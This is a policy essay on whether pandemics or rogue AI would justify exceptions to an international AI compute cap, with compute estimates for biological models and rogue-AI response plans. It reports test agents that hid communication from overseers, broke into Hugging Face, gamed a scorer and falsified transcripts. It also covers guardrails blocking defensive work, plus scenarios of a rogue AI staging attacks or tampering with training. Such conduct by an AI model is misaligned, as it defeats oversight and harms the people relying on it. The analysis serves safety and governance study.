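Existing models can handle some genetic sequences that were not in their training data. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that ESM2, a widely used protein model, can score a mutation in a protein it was not trained on. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) ran DNA sequences through the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and, without changing the model, used its internal activity to train simple classifiers that look for features relevant to biosecurity.

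Biohub, a research organisation in California, released a set of open models for protein structures in May (Biohub, 2026). One of them, ESMFold2, predicts how an antibody binds to its target. Biohub found that the model's accuracy kept improving when it made more predictions and ranked them by its own confidence. A ministry that could not train a larger model could therefore still get better answers by running this one for longer, unless the agreement also included a speed limit like Aguirre's.

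Vaccine and drug design is the only task in the table that might need a large training run. Forecasting an epidemic mostly means simulating how people infect one another, and a vaccine trial compares the number of cases in two groups of volunteers. Someone could train a neural network for either job, but the training would use far less computation than a compute limit would allow.

### What scientists used in 2020

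On 22 March 2020 the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, through which governments, universities and companies gave researchers free time on their supercomputers. *The CoViD-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium on Summit* (Messer, 2021) dates the first proposal to 24 March and the start of the first project to 26 March. By 15 May there were 50 active projects. Capacity grew from 330 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second) in March to 600 in November, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). The group's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists 114 projects and about 49,800 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI runs on. The consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022.

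Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran 11 of the projects. One team simulated the virus's outer envelope, a system of 305 million atoms, and found one of the ways the virus evades detection. Another used a random forest, a simple machine-learning method, to screen about 22,000 drugs for pairs that might work better together, and sent the five best pairs to a laboratory for testing. By September 2021 the 11 projects had received 1.42 million node-hours, where a node is one of Summit's 4,608 computers. At each node's peak speed of 43 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^23 operations. The total would be below 10^24 even if every simulation were wrongly counted as AI training.

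Folding@home, which simulates proteins on computers lent by volunteers, was larger. In less than three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, estimate that it peaked at 1.01 × 10^18 operations per second, five times the peak speed of Summit. Folding@home simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein motion, while a typical data set in the field covers a few millionths of a second. The simulations revealed more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, places where a drug might attach that do not show up in experimental snapshots. At its peak Folding@home performed 10^24 operations every 11.5 days, but a training cap would not have affected it because it was not training a model.

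Some projects did train AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one that would produce machine-learning models to score possible antiviral compounds. IBM used generative models to propose 3,000 new molecules against three viral targets. These projects were unlikely to approach the limit, since training even GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

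The Consortium supported only open, publishable work, according to *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* from the NSF, an American science funding agency, so its record does not show what vaccine companies were computing in private. Large biological models also barely existed in 2020, so scientists had little chance to ask for them. Still, the lessons the NSF drew from the experience concern organisation. It recommends a permanent system for reviewing proposals, along with data and software that are ready before a crisis. The Consortium's leaders proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* presents as preparation for future emergencies.

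### Limits on clusters and connections

Rules about hardware could have interfered with the 2020 effort much more than a training cap could have. The MIRI draft limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents, and the limit applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the GPUs in a Summit node have 96 gigabytes, so 14 nodes would exceed the limit. The simulation of the viral envelope ran on as many as 24,576 GPUs, or 4,096 nodes, which is about 300 times the limit.

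A national laboratory could still run the simulation if it declared its supercomputer and admitted inspectors. The inspectors would have to confirm that the machine was simulating a virus and not training a model, which may be difficult on old chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security, and it leaves open whether external measurements could verify every case. If verification failed, the MIRI draft would have the chips switched off, and the pandemic response could lose a supercomputer that nobody had tried to use for training.

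The draft's definition of a cluster creates a stranger problem for Folding@home. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Read literally, the last condition covers some 280,000 GPUs in volunteers' homes, and no inspector could monitor them all. These machines would be very poor at training a large model, because they contacted Folding@home's servers only at the beginning and end of each piece of work, which could take days. The drafters could solve the problem by exempting loosely connected simulation in advance. By contrast, Buterin's pause would have stopped the industrial AI chips in the Consortium's supercomputers but spared most of Folding@home, because it leaves consumer hardware alone.

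Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include limits on the bandwidth or delay of connections between chips, and two include limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision. A limit on connections would slow a simulation that spans thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange results, but it would hardly affect Folding@home. A limit on low-precision arithmetic would interfere less with scientific work, because AI developers usually train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while physical simulations mostly use 32 or 64.

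### Biological models and the cap

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives training compute estimates for Evo 2 and several other biological models. Figures for the smaller protein models come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026) and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports only that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. That ratio implies roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold. Basecamp Research published the figure for the largest of its EDEN DNA models when it launched the family in January 2026.

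| Model | Training FLOP | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | Free |
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | About 10^21 | Free |
| ProtBERT | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| AlphaFold | Roughly 1.5 × 10^22 | Probably needs approval |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 9.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| xTrimo | 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
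| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned |
| EDEN, largest version | 1.95 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned |

The entry for the smaller Evo 2 uses a standard approximation, in which training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, here one letter of DNA. The model has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^12, or about 9.4 × 10^22 operations.

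Three published models are therefore over the cap, though ESM3 exceeds it by only 7%, which is less than the uncertainty in such estimates. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens for EDEN, from which the approximation gives about 1.6 × 10^24. Basecamp's own figure is about a fifth higher. GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation as EDEN, though Basecamp calls EDEN comparable in scale to "GPT-4 class models".

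These models are exceptions. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI development, and its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Few have compute estimates, but those that do range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch thinks the quality and quantity of data limit the field more than compute does. Growth in the size of the largest models has also slowed. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the compute used for the largest protein language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, more slowly than before. EDEN, released almost a year after Evo 2, was slightly smaller.

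For most biological research, the approval rule would matter more than the ban. Retraining something like AlphaFold during an outbreak would probably require the inspectors' consent, and the draft sets no deadline for giving it. The list of approved techniques might also exclude a new design such as the one behind Evo 2. The draft partly addresses these problems by allowing carve-outs that create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the technical body granted one for medical research in advance, scientists could start most plausible projects without an emergency exception.

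### Training a new model or adapting an old one

Biologists often start from a model someone else trained. In Epoch's database, 253 of the 1,196 models are adaptations of existing ones, and 58 of those build on the ESM2 family. The Arc Institute, which led the work on the Evo 2 model, adapted it to design new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Its researchers trained the model further on thousands of similar phage genomes and tested 285 designs. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that 16 of them multiplied and suppressed the intended bacteria.

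The ministry could do the same for a new coronavirus. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, so a million genomes contain about 3 × 10^10 letters. Adapting the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 with one pass through that data would take about 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP for adapting an older model, which is enough for 13 passes, and a single pass would not need approval. Far fewer than a million genomes would be available in the first weeks of an outbreak, so the computation would be correspondingly smaller.

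Training a new model would also take a long time. The 100 Days Mission, a goal that the G7 governments backed in 2021, is to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could in theory perform Evo 2's training in 33 days. In practice it took "several months" on more than 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. If that means three months, the training took almost three times as long as it would in theory. At the same ratio, the ministry's run on 5,000 H100s would take about seven weeks instead of 17.5 days, which is about half of the 100 days available for the whole vaccine.

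By the eighth week, the vaccine would already be designed. In 2020 Moderna settled on its design within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturing and trials took most of the following eleven months. A model arriving in the eighth week could still help with treatments or later variants, because a pandemic can last for years. But if the need lasts that long, the ministry has time to apply for an ordinary medical carve-out.

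But existing models can fail on something new. By April 2020, laboratories had worked out the structures of only 8 of the virus's 29 proteins. A group at Stony Brook University tried to predict others by combining simulation with the output of an existing machine-learning server. Messer reports that the group's hardest problem was a lack of usable predictions from the server, whose models had not been trained on these proteins. Newer models are much better, but they might also fail on a pathogen that resembled nothing in their training data. Adapting an existing model would be the obvious first step. A larger run would make sense only if adaptation had failed and there were enough new data for a larger model to learn something more.

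A government might also want a stronger general-purpose AI to help its scientists. This would be a much bigger request, since according to Epoch the largest biological runs are about a hundred times smaller than those behind frontier AI. The cap is meant to prevent frontier-scale runs. Meanwhile, the ministry could keep using existing general-purpose models together with specialised ones. For example, Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* describes a connection that lets Claude models use EDEN to design antibiotics and rank vaccine targets for drug-resistant bacteria.

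### The danger from the same models

A model that understands a virus well enough to help stop it may also help someone make it more dangerous. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 therefore set a reporting threshold for biology a thousand times lower than the one for other models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences if it used more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its reasoning counts against an exception that would give biology more compute than other fields.

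The knowledge that would make a DNA model useful in a pandemic can also make it dangerous. As a precaution, Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model. As intended, the model's scores had no correlation with how well human viral proteins function, and its attempts to generate such proteins were essentially random. But the exclusion also made the strongest open DNA model nearly useless against the kind of virus that causes a pandemic. To use Evo 2 on a new coronavirus, the ministry would have to restore the knowledge that its developers left out. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training may undo the safeguard.

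A compute limit does little to control this. The adaptation would fit under the MIRI draft's ceiling for older models and might use too little compute to involve inspectors. A limit has even less effect on smaller tools. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on eight GPUs, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023 prices, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* concludes that compute controls are impractical for most such programs. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) focuses on the smallest version of ESM3 because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it. Few developers add their own protections. Epoch found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the models in its database, and more than half of the models that had them were frontier language models.

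Refusing a pandemic exception would not prevent dangerous biological models from being built, because most can be trained within the limit. The danger is still a good reason to attach conditions to an exception, because an emergency run might train on the viral data that careful developers leave out, using more compute than any earlier biological model. The approvers should care at least as much about who receives the finished weights as about the number of operations.

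### Evidence that would justify an exception

A realistic rehearsal could test whether a pandemic response would need computation above the limit. Organisers would strip the training data of everything scientists have learned about one family of viruses, then reveal that knowledge gradually, as in a real outbreak. One team could run existing models and adapt them with up to 10^23 FLOP, while another could train a new model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both would have 100 days, and a secure laboratory would test their vaccine and drug designs without knowing which team had produced them. For safety, the organisers could choose a family that infects only bacteria, although success against those viruses might not carry over to human ones.

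Some evidence suggests that larger models help. Brixi and colleagues compared two versions of Evo 2 and found that the larger one, trained with 24 times as much compute, was more sensitive to deletions in certain small RNA genes. Its scores also tracked the stability of human messenger RNA more closely, which could have practical value because messenger RNA is the active ingredient of several Covid vaccines. But better scores on biological tests do not show that patients would get a vaccine sooner, particularly when trials and manufacturing take most of the time.

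Even a clear advantage for the larger model would justify an emergency exception only if the advantage came from data that did not exist until people fell ill, and if adapting a stored model with the same data did not work nearly as well. If the larger model performed better because it had learned more general biology, governments could train it before any outbreak, under a medical carve-out and without a deadline.

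## Would defence against a rogue AI need computation above the limit?

Unlike a virus, a rogue AI might study the plans for stopping it, and it might also be more capable than any model its opponents may legally train. This is why Bengio wants defensive laboratories to keep comparable systems ready. Without such laboratories, defenders might have to exceed the cap during a crisis. Whether that would help depends on how strong the hostile system is and how much warning the defenders have.

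### Four threats

An AI system could escape its operators without being stronger than the models the agreement permits. A stronger system could come from a party that secretly breaks the limit, or from a state or company that never accepted it. People could also attack with AI that does exactly what they tell it.

| Threat | What defenders would need first | When a new model above the cap might help |
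|---|---|---|
| Escaped system no stronger than permitted models | Inference on existing models, some adaptation | Almost never |
| Stronger system built by a violator | The same, while others cut off its chips | If it surpasses every existing model and the crisis lasts for weeks |
| Stronger system built outside the agreement | The same, plus controls on chip sales | If defenders see it coming months ahead |
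| Human attackers using AI | Inference, and repairs to weak systems | If the attackers have a stronger model |

Defenders start with an advantage over an escaped system of ordinary strength. Its developer probably still has a copy of the weights, which defenders can study and use to adapt another model to recognise the system's behaviour. Defenders also own the data centres, so they can run more copies of their own models. The escaped system might still be hard to get rid of. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a swarm of modestly capable systems that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. A larger model would not give defenders access to all those devices.

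Exceeding the cap does not by itself give a violator an advantage. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, and the largest of these took roughly 10^26 FLOP to train, so a secret run of 10^25 would at first produce nothing that defenders lacked. This would change as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years after the signing would match a run of 2.7 × 10^26 at the time of signing, while a legal run of 10^24 would match only 2.7 × 10^25. Defenders would then have weaker models unless somebody let them exceed the cap.

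Even with permission to exceed the limit, defenders would be late, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days. If they had as many chips as the violator and discovered its model on the day training ended, they would be a month behind. With three times as many chips, they would still need almost ten days. Adapting an existing model is much faster. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could use up the MIRI draft's allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about 14 hours.

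A project outside the agreement may be harder to detect, because no inspectors visit it. But unless its owners already have a large data centre, they must build one and acquire chips for it, which could take months. All the parties would have reason to fear the project, so they could raise the cap together through the ordinary procedure. Defenders with enough time to train a new model may therefore not need an emergency exception.

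Human attackers can use AI to make a very large number of attempts at low cost. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a hard mathematical problem in minutes, for a few hundred dollars. The three, who work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, want the national laboratories to run AI agents on a similar scale to find threats first. This work is mostly inference, which a training cap does not restrict. They admit they have no satisfactory answer to small groups that use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The measures they discuss include rapid medical countermeasures and safeguards on models, neither of which depends on a larger training run.

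### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the test's automated scorer, which they were trying to fool, rather than for the answers.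 According to Fortune (2026), most of their 17,600 actions failed, but they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

The agents were not fully rogue, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the break-in ended on 13 July. OpenAI's technical report says that an earlier alert, on 27 June, led responders to agents using the message board, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the company took the compromised software offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and within about two days agents had built a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw. The report also says that guardrails OpenAI already uses in its products would have detected the activity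 as unsafe.

Hugging Face also relied on existing AI. A language model that sorts its security alerts helped reveal the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that it had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

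Hugging Face's main difficulties were handling alerts and finding a model that would analyse the attack. Its systems raised alerts during the attack but did not connect them or rank them as urgent enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. When staff sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, the models' guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own hardware. It now advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Its disclosure mentions no shortage of computing power.

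The analysis probably needed little computation. Suppose the model processed 10,000 tokens for each of the 17,600 actions and used 40 billion parameters per token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the job would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Eight H100s could do that in about 75 minutes at 40% utilisation. These assumptions are invented, but even if they were too low by a factor of a thousand, the total would be far below 10^24 operations. METR's inquiry needed more because the agents' transcripts were so long. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits for running models, which at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would rent 1,000 H100s for eight days. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so a better model might have helped.

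A training cap could still have changed what happened. GLM-5.2 very probably took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. If the MIRI cap had already been in force, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker model, but OpenAI could not have trained the attacking models either.

Limits on inference would hinder defenders much more. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control inference as well as training. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. After the events of July 2026, negotiators might be less willing to leave inference unrestricted. A company in Hugging Face's position might then need emergency permission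 to run a model it already had if inspectors could not verify its chips.

### What response plans rely on

Gruetzemacher's plan mostly takes computation away from the rogue AI. It covers incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. For an AI that deliberately resists control, the responses escalate as follows:

| Class | Response | Expected disruption |
|---|---|---|
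| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | One data centre at most |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, international coordination | Serious damage to infrastructure and supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

Countermeasure AI appears by name only in the mildest class, where a developer can usually handle the incident alone. Gruetzemacher adds in a footnote that specialised AI tools for fighting a rogue AI would belong in Class 1, but does not examine them.

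Those tools come from a 2025 paper by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute. As Gruetzemacher describes it, Vermeer compares three global options: specialised AI, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a wide area. One kind of specialised AI would find and delete the rogue AI. Another, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. Both are hypothetical. The first would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI, and Vermeer is unsure that the vermin could compete. A complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial one could still disrupt the rogue AI but probably wouldn't stop it from spreading.

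Vermeer would use the specialised AI to contain the rogue system. Gruetzemacher would mainly use it afterwards, because people can cut off computing, networks or power faster than it can. It would then find dormant copies before anyone restored the infrastructure.

This later stage is the best time for a long training run, because successful containment gives defenders extra weeks. But containment may have shut down the data centres that the run needs. Petrie's off-switches, unlike Buterin's, would let authorities license one data centre and leave the rest off. The one large data centre still running would then be an obvious target for a rogue AI that had lost its other computers.

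Gruetzemacher puts more hope in preparations that work even against a much smarter opponent. Robots could be designed to stop unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation. Power plants could have manual shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. Gruetzemacher thinks these measures might also deter an AI from trying to take over, because it would be more likely to fail. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence works on a system that may not respond to threats as people do. They recommend training dedicated teams and putting resources in place before an AI escapes, and studying rogue behaviour on a machine with no outside connection.

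Governments have begun to plan for such incidents too. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Their own proposals are mainly for prevention and monitoring, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

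### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The MIRI draft relies on states, not a rival AI, to stop a violator. Its article on Protective Actions permits sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is building superintelligence. A state may act before the work begins if it has credible evidence that a violation is imminent. Unless time is short, it should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

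The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end when the threat does. The state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

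This approach works best while the forbidden model is still in training. A 29-day run gives other states some time to find it, and the draft gathers chips into declared sites partly so that states can disable them. The approach works much less well once the violator has copied the finished weights elsewhere. The article concerns superintelligence, so it might not cover an escaped system of ordinary strength. If the violator were China or the United States, other states could hardly rely on its promise not to retaliate against an air strike.

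Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could fail in this way. World leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A defensive exception for a very large run would present the same choice, except that the agreement would formally survive.

### Whether defenders need an AI as strong as the attacker's

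The best argument for a comparable AI is speed. Hugging Face says that AI analysis allowed it to match the attacker's pace. The company also warns, in remarks Fortune quotes, that AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster, and that they produce more evidence for defenders to interpret. Generous and colleagues argue that a government cannot know what an adversary's AI might discover unless it runs comparable systems itself. If a hostile model could find flaws that no permitted model can, defenders might gain little by running more copies of weaker models.

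However, a defensive AI would resemble the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would need strong hacking skills, persistence and probably access to outside networks. It would also need weaker guardrails than commercial models have, since Hugging Face found that ordinary guardrails blocked defensive work. Training such a system in a hurry would be dangerous. OpenAI reports that when it trained the agents behind the July message board, agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet in ways nobody intended. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant this was. An emergency run would leave even less time to notice such a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

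A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the size of the threat. Suppose a rogue AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if defenders use existing models, and a new model would reduce this to 6%. Let *r* be the chance that the new model itself escapes and causes a catastrophe. Training it lowers the total risk only if

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.06 < 0.10,

which means that *r* must be below about 4.3%. If the model had only an even chance of being ready in time, *r* would have to be below about 2.2%. But if the original threat were 60% and the new model halved it, defenders could accept an *r* of up to 43%.

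All these numbers are invented, and in a real crisis nobody would know the true values well. The calculation also assumes that the same people face both risks. That is roughly true when a rogue AI threatens everyone. But a state defending itself against a human enemy gets most of the benefit from the new model, while the whole world shares the danger that the model escapes. The state would therefore accept a higher *r* than other countries should want it to, which is a reason not to let it decide alone.

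More computation may also do little against technologies that favour the attacker, which may include biological weapons. Even in fields where defence might eventually win, such as computer security, Scher and colleagues expect a dangerous period before defenders have fixed every important system.

If each of the 17,600 attempts at Hugging Face had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious breach, the attacker would have had an 83% chance of at least one. Cutting the attacker off after 1,000 attempts would have reduced that chance to 9.5%. To get the same result without responding faster, defenders would have had to make each attempt about 18 times less likely to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because agents learn from failure, but that makes an early response even more valuable. Hugging Face could have responded earlier by ranking its alerts better, which would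 not have required a new model.

However, researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI responded to the break-in by slowing its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026).

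The dispute depends partly on whether aligned AI systems could defend people against unaligned ones. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, points out that many projects to align AI with human aims seem to assume this, but says researchers have done little to test it. Its own proposed treaty would not exempt an international research institute. A useful test would have teams defend a realistic, isolated network against a stronger model. Some teams would get more compute for inference, some could adapt their model with up to 10^23 FLOP, and others would get a model as strong as the attacker's. If only the last group could defend the network, there would be a real case for an exception, or for training defensive models before a crisis.

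### When the AI causes the emergency

If an attack unlocks extra computation, a rogue AI has a reason to stage one. It might then take over the newly licensed chips or tamper with the model that defenders are training on them. It could fake the evidence of an attack, or carry out a real one and make it look like another government's work. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, by creating hard-to-trace weapons or spreading disinformation.

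The agents in OpenAI's test wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found successful substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all small in scale. An AI system could deceive approvers in the same way if they relied on its own logs to judge an alleged attack.

Better ways of checking claims would help against a fake attack but not against a real one that the AI had provoked. A small part of a rogue system could do damage, and the approvers, correctly judging it an emergency, might license the run that the rest of the system was waiting to exploit.

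The safest rule would let an alarm reduce the available computation automatically but never increase it. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that automatic emergency controls disconnect systems if the controls themselves fail. People would have to approve any extra computation separately, and it should run on chips with no connection to the affected networks. Defenders should first try adapting a model stored before the incident, because that gives a rogue AI less to steal or corrupt than a new, larger model would.

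A rogue AI could set off an alarm to shut down the defenders' computers. The defenders would therefore need a few isolated machines, with vetted models already installed, that keep working during an emergency shutdown. Those machines could stay within the training cap, but the parties would have to exempt them from the shutdown in advance.

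## Can a claim of emergency be checked, and a false one made unprofitable?

If people have to approve extra computation, they need a way to tell a real emergency from an invented one. This is fairly easy in an epidemic, because hospitals fill up and laboratories in other countries sequence the virus, so a government could not keep up a false claim for long. A rogue AI, however, may be known only to the government that reports it, and most of the evidence may be in data centres that the government does not want its rivals to enter.

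A claimant must also show that it needs forbidden computation, and a visible epidemic does not prove that. A government that wanted a forbidden model could wait for an outbreak and then apply without lying about the disease. Approvers might therefore require proof that adapting an existing model had failed. But Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose, and a developer could easily make an adaptation fail deliberately. The approvers could repeat the attempt themselves, since adaptation can take hours rather than weeks.

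### Evidence from the chips

Aarne and Petrie consider a government that has seen one of its models make a sophisticated attempt to game its training or safety tests. The government may want to warn others to take more care, but if it cannot prove what happened, they may suspect a trick to make them excessively cautious. Their example is a warning, but a request for an exemption deserves even more suspicion, because the government would be asking its rivals to keep to the cap while exceeding it.

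They propose that data centres keep verifiable records of most or all of their work, so that the evidence already exists when something goes wrong. Besides counting computation, the guarantee processors could show whether training included particular types of data, which tests the developer ran and their results. Even a military data centre with no outside connection could release short signed statements of this kind. Foreign experts might also question the model directly without learning how it works. If only a few suitable chips existed, a government could reserve them for tests of the finished model.

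These records would be harder for an AI system to fake than its own transcripts, which OpenAI's agents learned to falsify in July 2026. But a guarantee processor records what the AI chip computes, not what the model's commands do on ordinary servers. It could show that a model wrote an attack, but confirming that the attack worked would require the victim's logs. A government could also train a model to misbehave and then present a genuine record of the misbehaviour. Statements about the training data might expose this, if the approvers knew what to look for. The evidence would be weakest for an AI that had already escaped to unprotected machines, because nothing there would sign a record.

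Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could let some chips "go missing" and move them to a hidden data centre. A rogue AI would give the state a new excuse, because it could say that the AI had taken control of the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other parties could rebuild confidence by denying operating licences to missing chips. A government that had really lost its chips to a rogue AI should welcome this, so refusing to accept it would be a reason to doubt the government's story.

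### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said participants in a related dialogue would share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

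Little else about the channel is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, the day before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, that public statements did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what either should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack. A common model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which came out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, as Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) notes. The American and Russian centres still operate around the clock.

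Nothing announced so far lets either country use the channel to request extra computation, and an alert is not proof. But an alert could make a later claim more believable if the government sent it immediately, before it wanted anything, because it would have admitted losing control of its own system and gained nothing in return. Rivals would have less reason to trust a government whose first alert arrived with a request for more computation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Signed test results could be suitable for such exchanges.

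### How many claims would be true

Even good evidence can mislead approvers if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that 1% of months hold a real emergency, which the affected state always reports, and that some state makes a false claim in 5% of the other months. Then 10,000 months would produce 100 true claims and 495 false ones, so only about 17% of claims would be true. If approvers then ran a check that passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, about 34% of the claims that passed would still be false.

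| Approvers' method | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| One check | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| Two independent checks | about 90 | about 5 | 95% |
| No check, but nine in ten false claims deterred | 100 | about 50 | 67% |

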